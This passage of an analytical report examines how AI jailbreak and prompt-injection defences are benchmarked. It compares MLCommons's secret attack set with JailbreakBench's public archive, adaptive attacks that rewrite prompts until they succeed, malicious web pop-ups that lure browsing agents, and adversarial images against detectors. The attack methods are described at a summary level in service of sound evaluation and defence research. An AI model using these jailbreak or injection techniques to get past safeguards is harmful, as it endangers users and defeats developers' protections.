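The average also mixes strong and weak attacks. Role-play and template jailbreaks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and jailbreaks that ask for the answer inside a fixed structure did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding tricks, direct commands to ignore the rules and small changes of wording did so 12.0% to 14.9% of the time, barely more than plain requests. A real attacker would choose role-play, which raises the unsafe rate about 25 points above that of plain requests, more than three times the headline figure. *AILuminate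 Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), which introduced version 0.5 of the benchmark, had already noted that weak attacks dilute the score because every attack counts equally.

### What readers can see

| | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | A taxonomy of jailbreak mechanisms and the categories tested | The jailbreaks used, the disguised prompts, the code, and which jailbreak went with which seed |
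| Judge | Its stages, scoring rubric, rules and measured error rates | Its component models, their prompts and the thresholds |
| Results | Each system's overall grade and gap; results by hazard and by attack category for all systems together | Each system's results by hazard and by attack category |

The taxonomy comes from version 0.7, a methods paper with no test results. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, argued that auditors can't judge a benchmark's coverage unless its makers explain why they included some attacks and left out others. The taxonomy sorts jailbreaks into eight categories and 17 narrower mechanisms, with each jailbreak assigned to only one mechanism. The eleven reported jailbreaks therefore cover at most 11 of the 17 mechanisms. They also miss one category, content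 framing and deception, because MLCommons dropped the only jailbreak in it. Readers can work this out without knowing the attacks, but they can't tell whether each jailbreak is a strong or recent example of its kind.

MLCommons withholds the attacks for both of the usual reasons, misuse and overfitting.

The misuse argument is weaker here than for DNA screening, because all the jailbreaks were already in circulation. Publishing the finished prompts would still save an attacker some work, since MLCommons tried each jailbreak with various settings and kept the most successful ones. Developers also can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

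Preventing overfitting is the better reason for keeping the attacks secret, although secrecy only partly prevents it. A developer can read the public taxonomy, collect published jailbreaks from each category and train on them. The University of Bologna had a similar advantage in NIST's sealed morph test. The 264 seeds also come from the public practice half of AILuminate, MLCommons's main safety benchmark.

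MLCommons withholds the detailed results for each system because they aren't accurate enough. One of its members proposed that results this sensitive include margins of error, and MLCommons agreed. It can't yet calculate suitable margins because the judge gives only a yes-or-no answer and each hazard has just 24 seeds. MLCommons plans to publish the detailed results in later versions, but expects to keep those on indiscriminate weapons pooled across systems.

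### Who may inspect the attacks

MLCommons keeps the full record of prompts, responses, human labels and scores, and promises authorised auditors and trusted researchers access under controlled conditions. So far it has reported only one such review, in which a member organisation examined the attack implementations. The paper doesn't name the organisation, describe its findings, or explain who qualifies for access or how to apply. IBBIS, by contrast, has published its rules for access to the Paraphrase Project data, including a right to challenge a refusal.

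A member's review is better than none, but members help to build the benchmark and may want it to succeed. An outside auditor could check whether MLCommons follows its rule against testing any model that it used to make or tune the attacks, which might work unusually well on that model. MLCommons broke this rule with Qwen 2.5 7B, which helped to generate one jailbreak and to choose settings for the others. It noticed the overlap after running the tests, kept the results and disclosed the problem. It calculates that removing the jailbreak Qwen helped to generate would not change the system's grade. Nobody outside MLCommons could have found the overlap from the published material.

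Developers' access to the attacks has also changed. In 2025, Goel and colleagues were privately describing the attacks to the owners of the systems they had tested, as security researchers do with software flaws. This helps owners fix weaknesses, but they are also the people most able to overfit to the attacks. Version 1.0 recommends telling developers only in general terms how a system failed.

### BenchRisk's case for secrecy

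MLCommons supports its policy with BenchRisk, the October 2025 framework that McGregor and colleagues used to score 26 benchmarks for longevity. They listed 57 failure modes, or ways a benchmark can mislead its users, and 196 practices that reduce the risk. Each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1 and starts with a likelihood of 1. Its risk is its severity multiplied by its likelihood, and a benchmark earns points for the risk it removes.

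One failure mode is unlimited testing by developers, which the team gave a severity of 0.8. AILuminate restricts testing on demand, which the team judged to cut the likelihood by 0.7:

- Risk without the restriction: 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.80
- Risk with the restriction: 0.8 × (1.0 − 0.7) = 0.24
- Points earned: 0.80 − 0.24 = 0.56, which the paper rounds to 0.6

WinoGrande, a public test of common-sense reasoning, has no such restriction and gets no points for this failure mode. The longevity score is the sum of the points for all the failure modes related to ageing, rescaled to 100. Six of the 26 benchmarks scored 0, and MLCommons (2026) reports a median of 5.

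AILuminate scored highest, but it had an advantage. McGregor and colleagues based their list of failure modes on problems MLCommons encountered while making its first safety benchmark, then expanded the list while MLCommons was fixing those problems in AILuminate. They acknowledge that this probably favours the benchmarks they scored first. Some of them also worked on AILuminate, and McGregor is a co-author of the jailbreak benchmark. AILuminate's score also depends on its hidden prompts, so it shouldn't be applied to a jailbreak test with public seeds.

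Of the seven tests the team compared with AI systems' actual progress, only the private version of ARC-AGI had a high longevity score. It also lasted longest, but McGregor and colleagues say they need more long-lived benchmarks before they can make an empirical case for the score. Even ARC-AGI's hidden test now seems less reliable, because competitors ran about 10,000 evaluations on it over four years and its creators suspect that systems are overfitted to it.

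*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) provides more direct evidence for the overfitting argument. The researchers tested guardrail models, which screen prompts for harmful requests, on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Every model did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy but was 57.2 percentage points less accurate on the new prompts than on the public ones. Some of that gap must come from the prompts themselves, since the public ones were openly harmful, while the purpose of the new ones was hidden in a plausible context. The study would be stronger if the two sets had been equally difficult, as Haimes and colleagues tried to ensure with their new TruthfulQA questions.

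### JailbreakBench's case for publishing

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) took the opposite view in *JailbreakBench*. They published 100 harmful requests, 100 harmless ones on the same topics, and a growing archive of successful jailbreaks with the responses they produced. Anyone can submit a new attack or defence. Within two months, other researchers were using the archive, and Google's Gemini 1.5 team used the project's materials.

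They mainly argue that other people must be able to repeat the work. Chao and colleagues complain that many jailbreak studies withhold their prompts or depend on closed code. MLCommons's experience supports them. It sometimes failed to match the success rates in the papers it took its jailbreaks from, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as success. One study may count any response that isn't a refusal, while another counts only responses with useful instructions. With the original prompts and responses, a reader can apply a single definition to both studies.

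Chao and colleagues also argue that developers can use the archive to train defences. This argument is weaker against MLCommons, because its jailbreaks come from work that developers can already find.

JailbreakBench's requests have become too easy even though they are public, as the study of layered defences found. A secret list could become just as easy, but outsiders would have to rely on its owner to notice.

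### Old attacks aimed at other models

Version 1.0 tests resistance to known jailbreaks, which MLCommons took from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. Some are several years old, and newer models may resist these because their developers have trained against them. The benchmark can help find systems that lack basic protection, but a good score is only weak evidence that a system will resist new techniques.

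Because the jailbreaks are secret, readers can't judge how old the set is. MLCommons could fix this by publishing the year each jailbreak first appeared. That would narrow down the possible jailbreaks a little, but it would reveal far less than publishing the prompts.

The attacks also don't adapt. Each disguised request is a single message, which MLCommons doesn't revise after seeing the response. Some of the jailbreaks are found by a program that repeatedly queries a model and rewrites the prompt until it works. MLCommons runs this search on one model and then uses the resulting prompts on others, so that no tested system faces attacks made specially for it. This makes the comparison fairer, except in Qwen's case, but it means that even the prompts found by search stay fixed during testing.

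Chao and colleagues note that attacks carried over from an undefended model give only a lower limit on what the worst attacker could achieve. Judging errors aside, the 18.65% is also a lower limit, and in other studies attacks adapted to a defence did much better than fixed ones. MLCommons could run its search programs against each tested system without showing them to anyone, so secrecy doesn't cause this weakness, but it does stop other people from running the same programs.

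### Three systems that did better under attack

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe responses to the disguised requests than to the plain ones. The paper offers several possible explanations:

- The system recognised the jailbreak and refused, either because it is robust or because it refuses anything that looks like a jailbreak.
- The system couldn't decode or follow the disguised request, so its answer was harmless.
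- The judge couldn't understand a disguised answer and wrongly called it safe.

A buyer would want to know which explanation is right. If the system doesn't understand an encoded request, an upgrade may enable it to understand and answer that request. A system that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak may also turn away honest users who ask for a role-play.

An outsider who had the attack set could test all of these explanations, because anyone with suitable hardware can run the three systems. They could put harmless requests into the same disguises to see whether a system reacts to the disguise alone, ask the system to restate a disguised request to see whether it understood, and read a sample of the answers to check the judge's decisions. Without the attack set, an outsider can try the same experiments with other public jailbreaks, which would reveal something about the systems but might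 not explain these particular scores. Goel and colleagues found that systems respond so differently to individual attacks that the results "depend critically on the choice of tactics".

MLCommons could run these checks itself and publish only the totals. It says it may test separately for refusals caused by the disguise and refusals caused by the harmful request.

### A judge that raises too many alarms

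MLCommons tested the judge on 859 responses that people had labelled. The judge misclassified 16.4% of the unsafe responses as safe and 37.9% of the safe responses as unsafe. MLCommons had tuned it to miss few unsafe responses, accepting more false alarms, but says both rates are still above its target.

These rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. If a share p of responses is truly unsafe, a judge with these error rates would report:

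0.836p + 0.379(1 − p)

At its published error rates, the judge would flag at least 37.9% of responses as unsafe, even if every response were safe. Yet it flagged only 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% under attack, so its false alarm rate must have been much lower in the main test. This is probably because the labelled responses used to measure the error rates were harder to judge. Plain refusals are easy to recognise, and the main test probably contained many more of them. The published error rates are therefore a useful warning about the judge, but readers can't use them to correct the scores.

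This uncertainty affects the Resilience Gap. Subtracting one rate from the other cancels the judge's errors only if they are equally common in both conditions, and according to the paper, responses to jailbreaks are harder to judge. A false alarm rate eight or nine points higher under attack could by itself produce the whole 7.57-point gap. The judge could also have missed unsafe answers in code, which would make the true gap larger.

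The human labels have limits too. Nine reviewers labelled the same 40 responses and mostly agreed on which were unsafe, with a reliability of 0.88, but a single reviewer labelled the rest. The labelled set contains no responses to two jailbreaks that MLCommons added later.

Some of the hazard results depend on very few unsafe responses. With 24 seeds and eight systems, each hazard has 192 responses to plain requests, so the 1.56% unsafe rate for violent crime represents three responses. Under attack, the rate rose to 16.67%, the largest increase of any hazard. The increase is too large to be chance alone, but judging a few of the responses to plain requests differently would change its size noticeably.

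The way MLCommons chose the seeds adds to the doubt. It tried the candidates on 12 systems and kept only those that drew at least two unsafe responses (17%), according to the judge. The violent-crime seeds may have drawn so few unsafe responses later because the systems in that first trial were weaker, or because some of the earlier unsafe verdicts were false alarms.

### Version 1.1 and the missing schedule

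MLCommons plans to take the seeds for version 1.1 from AILuminate's hidden official set instead of the public practice set. It also plans to use a new judge, more human labels, checked more carefully, a wider range of systems, and more jailbreaks in every category. The hidden seeds should reduce overfitting, and the new judge should help explain the three negative gaps. None of the announced changes would adapt the attacks to each system.

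The benchmark has no fixed refresh schedule. In its Q&A on version 0.5, MLCommons promised "regular updates" after version 1.0, which it expected to release in the first quarter of 2026. Version 1.0 came out at least six months late, and its paper gives no date for version 1.1. NIST has no fixed timetable for adding morphs either, but it has been adding them for years.

For AILuminate, MLCommons is building a system that replaces prompts when measurements show that they no longer work well, for example because almost every AI system passes them. It has reserve prompts ready and hopes to extend the approach to its security benchmarks in the long term. This is more sensible than replacing prompts on a fixed date, but it can miss an outdated jailbreak, because a jailbreak can still separate strong systems from weak ones long after attackers have stopped using it. To identify outdated jailbreaks,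 MLCommons would also have to track the ones in current use. When it announced the taxonomy in February 2026, MLCommons said it would review the categories periodically as new jailbreaks appeared. Those reviews would help if MLCommons also replaced the attacks.

Updating the attacks also makes scores from different versions hard to compare. In version 0.5, MLCommons reported a gap of 19.81 points for 39 text systems, none of which did better under attack. The gap later fell to 7.57 points, but MLCommons had changed the systems, seeds, attacks and judge, and it warns against reading the fall as an improvement in safety.

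It could separate these effects by running the old attacks on the new systems and the new attacks on the old ones, with the same seeds and judge throughout. The systems all have downloadable weights, so the old ones should still be available. Publishing the four average gaps would show whether the systems had become more resistant or the attacks weaker, without revealing any prompts.

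## Defences retested by attackers who adapt

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security researchers still follow this principle because a defence's design is hard to hide for long. Employees change jobs, customers take products apart, and attackers learn a lot by trying different attacks and watching how the defence responds.

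Kerckhoffs's principle means that a tester should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. Static tests rarely meet that standard, since the people who wrote their attacks had usually never seen the defence. The principle concerns the defence, so it doesn't oblige anyone to publish attack tools.

### The record in image recognition

In image recognition, adversarial examples are images with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a decade in which defences stopped the existing attacks and then failed against new ones designed to defeat them. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten proposed methods of detecting such images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference. Seven relied on an effect that hid the information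 standard attacks used to choose their changes. The classifiers looked robust until the researchers found ways around this masking.

The 2018 paper also gave rules for testing. The attacker should start once the defence is complete, and start again if the developers change it. Testers should also combine their attacks image by image. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on 40 of 100 images, and 10 of those images are the same. Each attack alone has a success rate of 40%, but an attacker who can use both succeeds on 40 + 40 − 10 = 70 images, or 70%.

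Developers then began to include adaptive attacks in their own papers, but these attacks were often weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences whose developers had already tried to test them this way. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the team concluded that testers can't automate adaptive attacks and must tune them to each defence. A published attack generator therefore gives testers a starting point, but they still have to tune it.

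### Twelve defences and 500 contestants

By 2025, most researchers who defended language models were again testing against fixed attacks. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported new tests of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Three defences add instructions to the prompt, three retrain the model, four are separate filters, and two use information the attacker presumably lacks to detect tampering.

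The team used four families of attack:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress.
- Search programs keep a pool of attempts and have a language model rewrite the promising ones.
- Human attackers write and revise attempts by hand. More than 500 people took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

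For each defence, the team chose the attacks it expected to work best. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences, although the developers of most of these defences had originally reported success rates near zero. For example, two defences that add instructions to the prompt let through as few as 1% of the static attacks in AgentDojo, a test for AI agents, but more than 95% of the adapted ones. AgentDojo's attacks are public, so a withheld generator can't explain why the 1% figure was misleading.

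The search program beat a defence called MELON 76% of the time without any information about it, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its paper and code. Keeping the design secret would therefore have stopped some attacks but would not have made MELON secure.

The contestants beat every challenge without knowing which defences they faced. On a subset of the scenarios, the search program succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants 100%. That comparison favours the contestants, because a scenario counted as beaten if any one of hundreds of them beat it.

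These figures can't rank the twelve defences, because the team tested them on different benchmarks. The team also gave its attackers a lot of computing power and let the search program see the filters' confidence scores, which a commercial service could hide. The results show that a determined attacker can break these defences, but not how often this happens in practice. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which retests other defences in a similar way, describes its results as a harder test, not a correction of the original papers. That seems fair here too, because the near-zero rates may have been accurate for the attacks the developers used.

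### Why the gap varies

Later studies found smaller gaps between static and adaptive tests. In June 2026, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* tested seven defences and an undefended model, comparing the most successful static attack on each with the most successful adaptive one. On the model Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

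Part of the 20.1-point increase may come from the choice of cases. The researchers ran the static attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on 40, which they call a "vulnerable subset". If those 40 were easier to attack from the start, the increase overstates the effect of adaptation. Reporting the static results for the same 40 cases would show by how much.

The strength of the attacker matters too. MELON was among the seven defences, and adaptive attacks beat it at most 50% of the time, compared with 95% in the 2025 study, which used a different model and a different search. *SecOPD* (2026) shows the same effect within one study. It tested Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, and a new defence, SecOPD, against three attacks:

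| Defence | Static attacks | Basic adaptive attack | Strong adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 5.5% | 94.0% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 0.2% | 9.0% |

A tester who ran only the basic adaptive attack would have concluded that Meta-SecAlign was safer against adaptive attackers than against fixed attacks. SecOPD's 9.0% shows that a large gap isn't inevitable, at least against this attacker.

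The strong attack in that table came from a tool called PISmith, which made no progress against most of the defended models in *RAISED* (2026). *RAISED* leaves those runs out of its results on the grounds that a failed search is not evidence of a robust defence. *APEX* (2026) likewise omits a setting in which the AutoDojo search did little better than the original attacks. Both decisions are defensible, but if researchers routinely leave out failed searches, the gaps reported in papers will be larger than those that testers typically find.

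Another reason is that adaptive attackers usually get more tries. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* compares one fixed prompt per harmful request with an attacker that may write up to ten prompts. Across two models and four levels of defence, the attack success rate rose by 8 to 40 percentage points. The largest rise, from 34.0% to 74.3%, was on a model with no added defence.

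The researchers then hid the model's replies from the attacker, so that it knew only that each attempt had failed. They ran this test on 100 harmful requests with Qwen2.5-7B. Without a defence, the fixed prompts succeeded on 33 requests, the attacker that couldn't see replies on 70, and the attacker that could on 72. With a defence that both hardens the prompt and checks the answer, the figures were 11, 41 and 48. The two gaps split as follows:

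72 − 33 = (70 − 33) + (72 − 70) = 37 + 2

48 − 11 = (41 − 11) + (48 − 41) = 30 + 7

Most of the gap therefore came from trying again with new wording, and the small gains from reading the replies could be due to chance. If this holds for other models, a static benchmark could measure part of the gap by including ten varied prompts for each request and counting the defence as having failed on that request if any of them works.

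The gaps in this section measure how much more an attacker gains by adapting than by using fixed attacks. They are not comparable with the Resilience Gap in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, which measures the change from plain requests to fixed, disguised ones.

### Old pages, new pages and tuned pages

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) separates the effect of better attacks from the effect of tuning. The researchers tested AI agents that browse websites for a user. They built 360 web pages with pop-ups that look routine but lead to something harmful, such as a malicious download. For the adaptive test, they gave a language model a description of the defence and up to ten rounds to revise each pop-up. They then ran the chosen version three more times so that one lucky success didn't count.

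The tuned pages succeeded about 92% of the time, averaged over all the defences. But the untuned pages already averaged about 80%. Zhang and colleagues also ran the defences on pop-ups from an older public benchmark, which state their harmful purpose openly. These are the attack success rates for agents that work from screenshots:

| Defence | Older public pages | New fixed pages | New pages tuned to the defence |
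|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 92.0% | – |
| WARD-2B, a page detector | 0.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard, a screenshot detector | 17.3% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, which checks each action against the user's task | 32.7% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| ICD, which shows the agent examples of caution | 0.0% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

The first column covers only download pages and the agent's first click, so only large differences between it and the other columns are informative. WARD-2B did worse almost entirely because the new pages were unlike the older ones. Tuning the attacks added less than five points, so a static test with better attacks would have exposed the weakness. SnapGuard did nearly as well on the new fixed pages as on the old ones and would have looked good even on a brand-new static benchmark, but it lost 54 points when the attacks were tuned.

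The team also retrained WARD-2B on the new pages, which cut the success rate of the untuned attacks to zero. But the retrained detector raised false alarms on 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 76.7% for the other, up from 1.1% for both. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. The team measured the zero success rate on pages from the same collection as the training data, and does not report tuning the attacks again against the retrained detector.

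### Ready-made attacks that transfer

Tuning attacks to every new defence takes time and skill. It takes less work to tune them against several existing detectors at once and publish the results, in the hope that they also fool other detectors. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) did this for detectors of AI-generated images. Their benchmark, *RAID*, is unrelated to the RAID benchmark for machine-written text.

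They started with 4,800 real photographs and 19,200 images from four image generators. They altered each one at three strengths, changing every pixel by at most 8, 16 or 32 steps on a 255-step scale:

(4,800 + 19,200) × 3 = 72,000

The current version adds two more sets of 72,000, made with other attack methods, but the main results use the first set. The team tuned the changes to fool seven detectors together. These are the results at the middle strength:

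| Detectors | Attack | AUC on unaltered images | AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven | Tuned to the detector under test | About 0.7 to 0.99 | 0.00 to 0.05 |
| The seven | Tuned to the other six | About 0.7 to 0.99 | 0.02 to 0.36 |
| Nine others | The published images | 0.70 to 0.93 | 0.15 to 0.75 |

An AUC near zero means the detector rated almost every real photograph as more suspicious than the fakes. This is possible because the team altered the real photographs too.

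According to Eddoubi and colleagues, a detector that fails on RAID is not robust, but one that passes may still fail against an attack tuned to it. The experiments on the seven detectors support this. The detector that best resisted the transferred attacks, with an AUC of 0.36, fell to 0.00 when the team attacked it directly. RAID can therefore reveal a weak detector but can't reliably show which of two detectors would better resist a tuned attack. Because direct attacks broke all seven, the experiments don't show how RAID would score a robust detector.

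Small losses on RAID are also hard to interpret. The AUC of one of the nine other detectors fell from 0.85 to 0.75, a loss of about 13%. In a separate check on the original seven detectors, random noise of the same maximum size reduced AUC by between 10% and 16% on average. Some of the smaller losses may therefore reflect sensitivity to any noise.

Anyone can test a new detector on RAID in less than an hour, without access to an attack tool. But RAID's team didn't design its changes to the images to survive the compression and resizing that social networks apply, so a forger who posts images altered this way might fool detectors less often than the benchmark suggests. The team says that RAID needs frequent updates as new image generators appear. Developers can also overfit to it, as with any public test.

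Ready-made attacks may work less well for chatbots. In the study of layered defences, only 7% of the prompts that beat a defended Qwen model also worked when the researchers tried them once on Llama with the same defence. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that web pages tuned on one agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on two others behind the same defences. This is probably because most of those defences barely hindered the attacks, so the pages didn't depend on a weakness particular to one model. A benchmark maker who wants to publish transferable attacks should therefore report how often they transfer.

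### Believable numbers from a broken test

An evaluator can also get a wrong answer because of errors in the test software. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited an earlier prompt-injection benchmark and found four faults:

- The software delivered only 4 of the 43 attacks to the agent but counted all 43 as attack trials.
- It recorded a success whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the agent was using it for the user's own task.
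- It lacked files that some harmless tasks needed, and it blamed the defence for the resulting failures.
- It saved only overall percentages, so nobody could check individual runs.

Shaw rescored 258 recorded attack runs by looking at what the agent did with each tool. The attack success rate fell from 21.7% (56 runs) to 1.2% (3 runs). (The 21.7% in the June 2026 comparison is the same by coincidence.) For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 62.8% on the earlier benchmark and 0% on Shaw's corrected version. The rescoring is better evidence than the Llama result because it uses the same runs, while the Llama test also changed the attacks. The old software mostly repeated one crude attack, and the new version delivers 43 subtler ones.

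These errors exaggerated the danger, but similar errors could hide it. An attack that never reaches the agent can't succeed, so if the scoring rule had been correct, the delivery fault could have made a useless defence look perfect.

Shaw found the faults by comparing the software with its data; they weren't visible in the published percentages. This is strong evidence that someone outside the project should inspect a benchmark's code, attacks and records, but not that everyone should, because an auditor with managed access could have found the same faults. Shaw has released the new test software but is withholding the full attack suites and the results for each scenario until the final version of the paper is public. Outsiders can therefore check the method but can't yet recalculate all the corrected figures. The attacks are also static, and Shaw warns against reading the 0% as proof that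 Llama is safe.

### Do ordinary attackers adapt?

Many people who attack chatbots probably copy attacks that worked for others. If so, an adaptive test overstates the risk they pose, and a static test may measure it better. *The Attacker Moves Second* partly agrees, noting that filters can still block unsophisticated attacks. *RAISED* limits its claims to fixed attacks for a similar reason.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) tests its detector of unsafe prompts against an existing adaptive attack. The attack succeeded on 98% of 50 harmful requests with one model and 94% with another, and the detector flagged none of them. The researchers still claim that the detector catches new unsafe prompts from people who aren't adapting, which they call a different threat. But the attack was designed only to stop the model refusing and took no account of the detector,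 so someone could use it to get past the detector without knowing that the detector exists.

Adapting also takes fairly little computing power. The ten-attempt attacker in the study of layered defences was a small, freely available model that needed about four minutes per harmful request on a consumer graphics card. It did nearly as well without reading the replies.

The objection is stronger for choosing a defence, because protection against persistent attackers can inconvenience everyone else. On Qwen, adding a short safety reminder to each prompt cut the ten-attempt success rate from 74.3% to 60.3% and raised wrongful refusals from 9.6% to 10.8% on harmless prompts written to look harmful. The layered defence cut the success rate to 45.0% but raised wrongful refusals to 19.6%. Ordinary users would see far fewer wrongful refusals, since few of their prompts look harmful. Even so, a company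 that mostly faces copied attacks could reasonably choose the reminder.

None of these studies measures how often real attackers adapt, so a company can't use either kind of score alone to predict how many attacks will succeed. It can use its own logs to estimate what share of its attackers adapt, for example by checking how many blocked users try again with new wording.

### An evaluator with a private attacker

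An evaluator could keep its attack tool secret and still run adaptive tests. Developers would submit their defences, and the evaluator would attack each one and report the result. This would give developers the measurement they lose when a benchmark withholds a generator that searches for attacks, without giving the tool to criminals. The contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* worked roughly this way, with the organisers hosting the defences and contestants supplying the attacks, but it was a single event.

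A private attacker's score would be hard to interpret unless the evaluator published the number of attempts, the computing budget and what the attacker could see. The evaluator should also attack an undefended model as a control. *SecOPD*'s attacker succeeded against the undefended model 97.9% of the time, so a broken tool is unlikely to explain its 9.0% success rate against the new defence. The evaluator would need to measure wrongful refusals too, because otherwise a system that refused everything would get the best score.

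The service would need skilled staff as well as software if Tramèr and colleagues are right that adaptive attacks require tuning by hand. Language models in the search programs now do some of this tuning, but the contestants still found attacks that the programs missed.

Developers could overfit to a private attacker, just as they can to a sealed test set. REPLICANT succeeded against malware detectors that had trained on only half its techniques, which shows how narrow the resulting protection can be. Besides limiting submissions, the evaluator could keep some attack methods for a final test. It could also give developers a few of the successful attacks to help them fix the defence, then test the repaired version with new attacks.

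Outsiders could not check the private tool for faults like those Shaw found, so an independent auditor should have access to the code and the record of each run. The tool could also become stale. If it relies on a 2024 language model, it may miss attacks that a 2026 model would find, and developers would see only a reassuringly low score. The evaluator could reduce this risk by upgrading the model regularly and publishing its release date. Rerunning a few old defences after each upgrade would keep the scores comparable.
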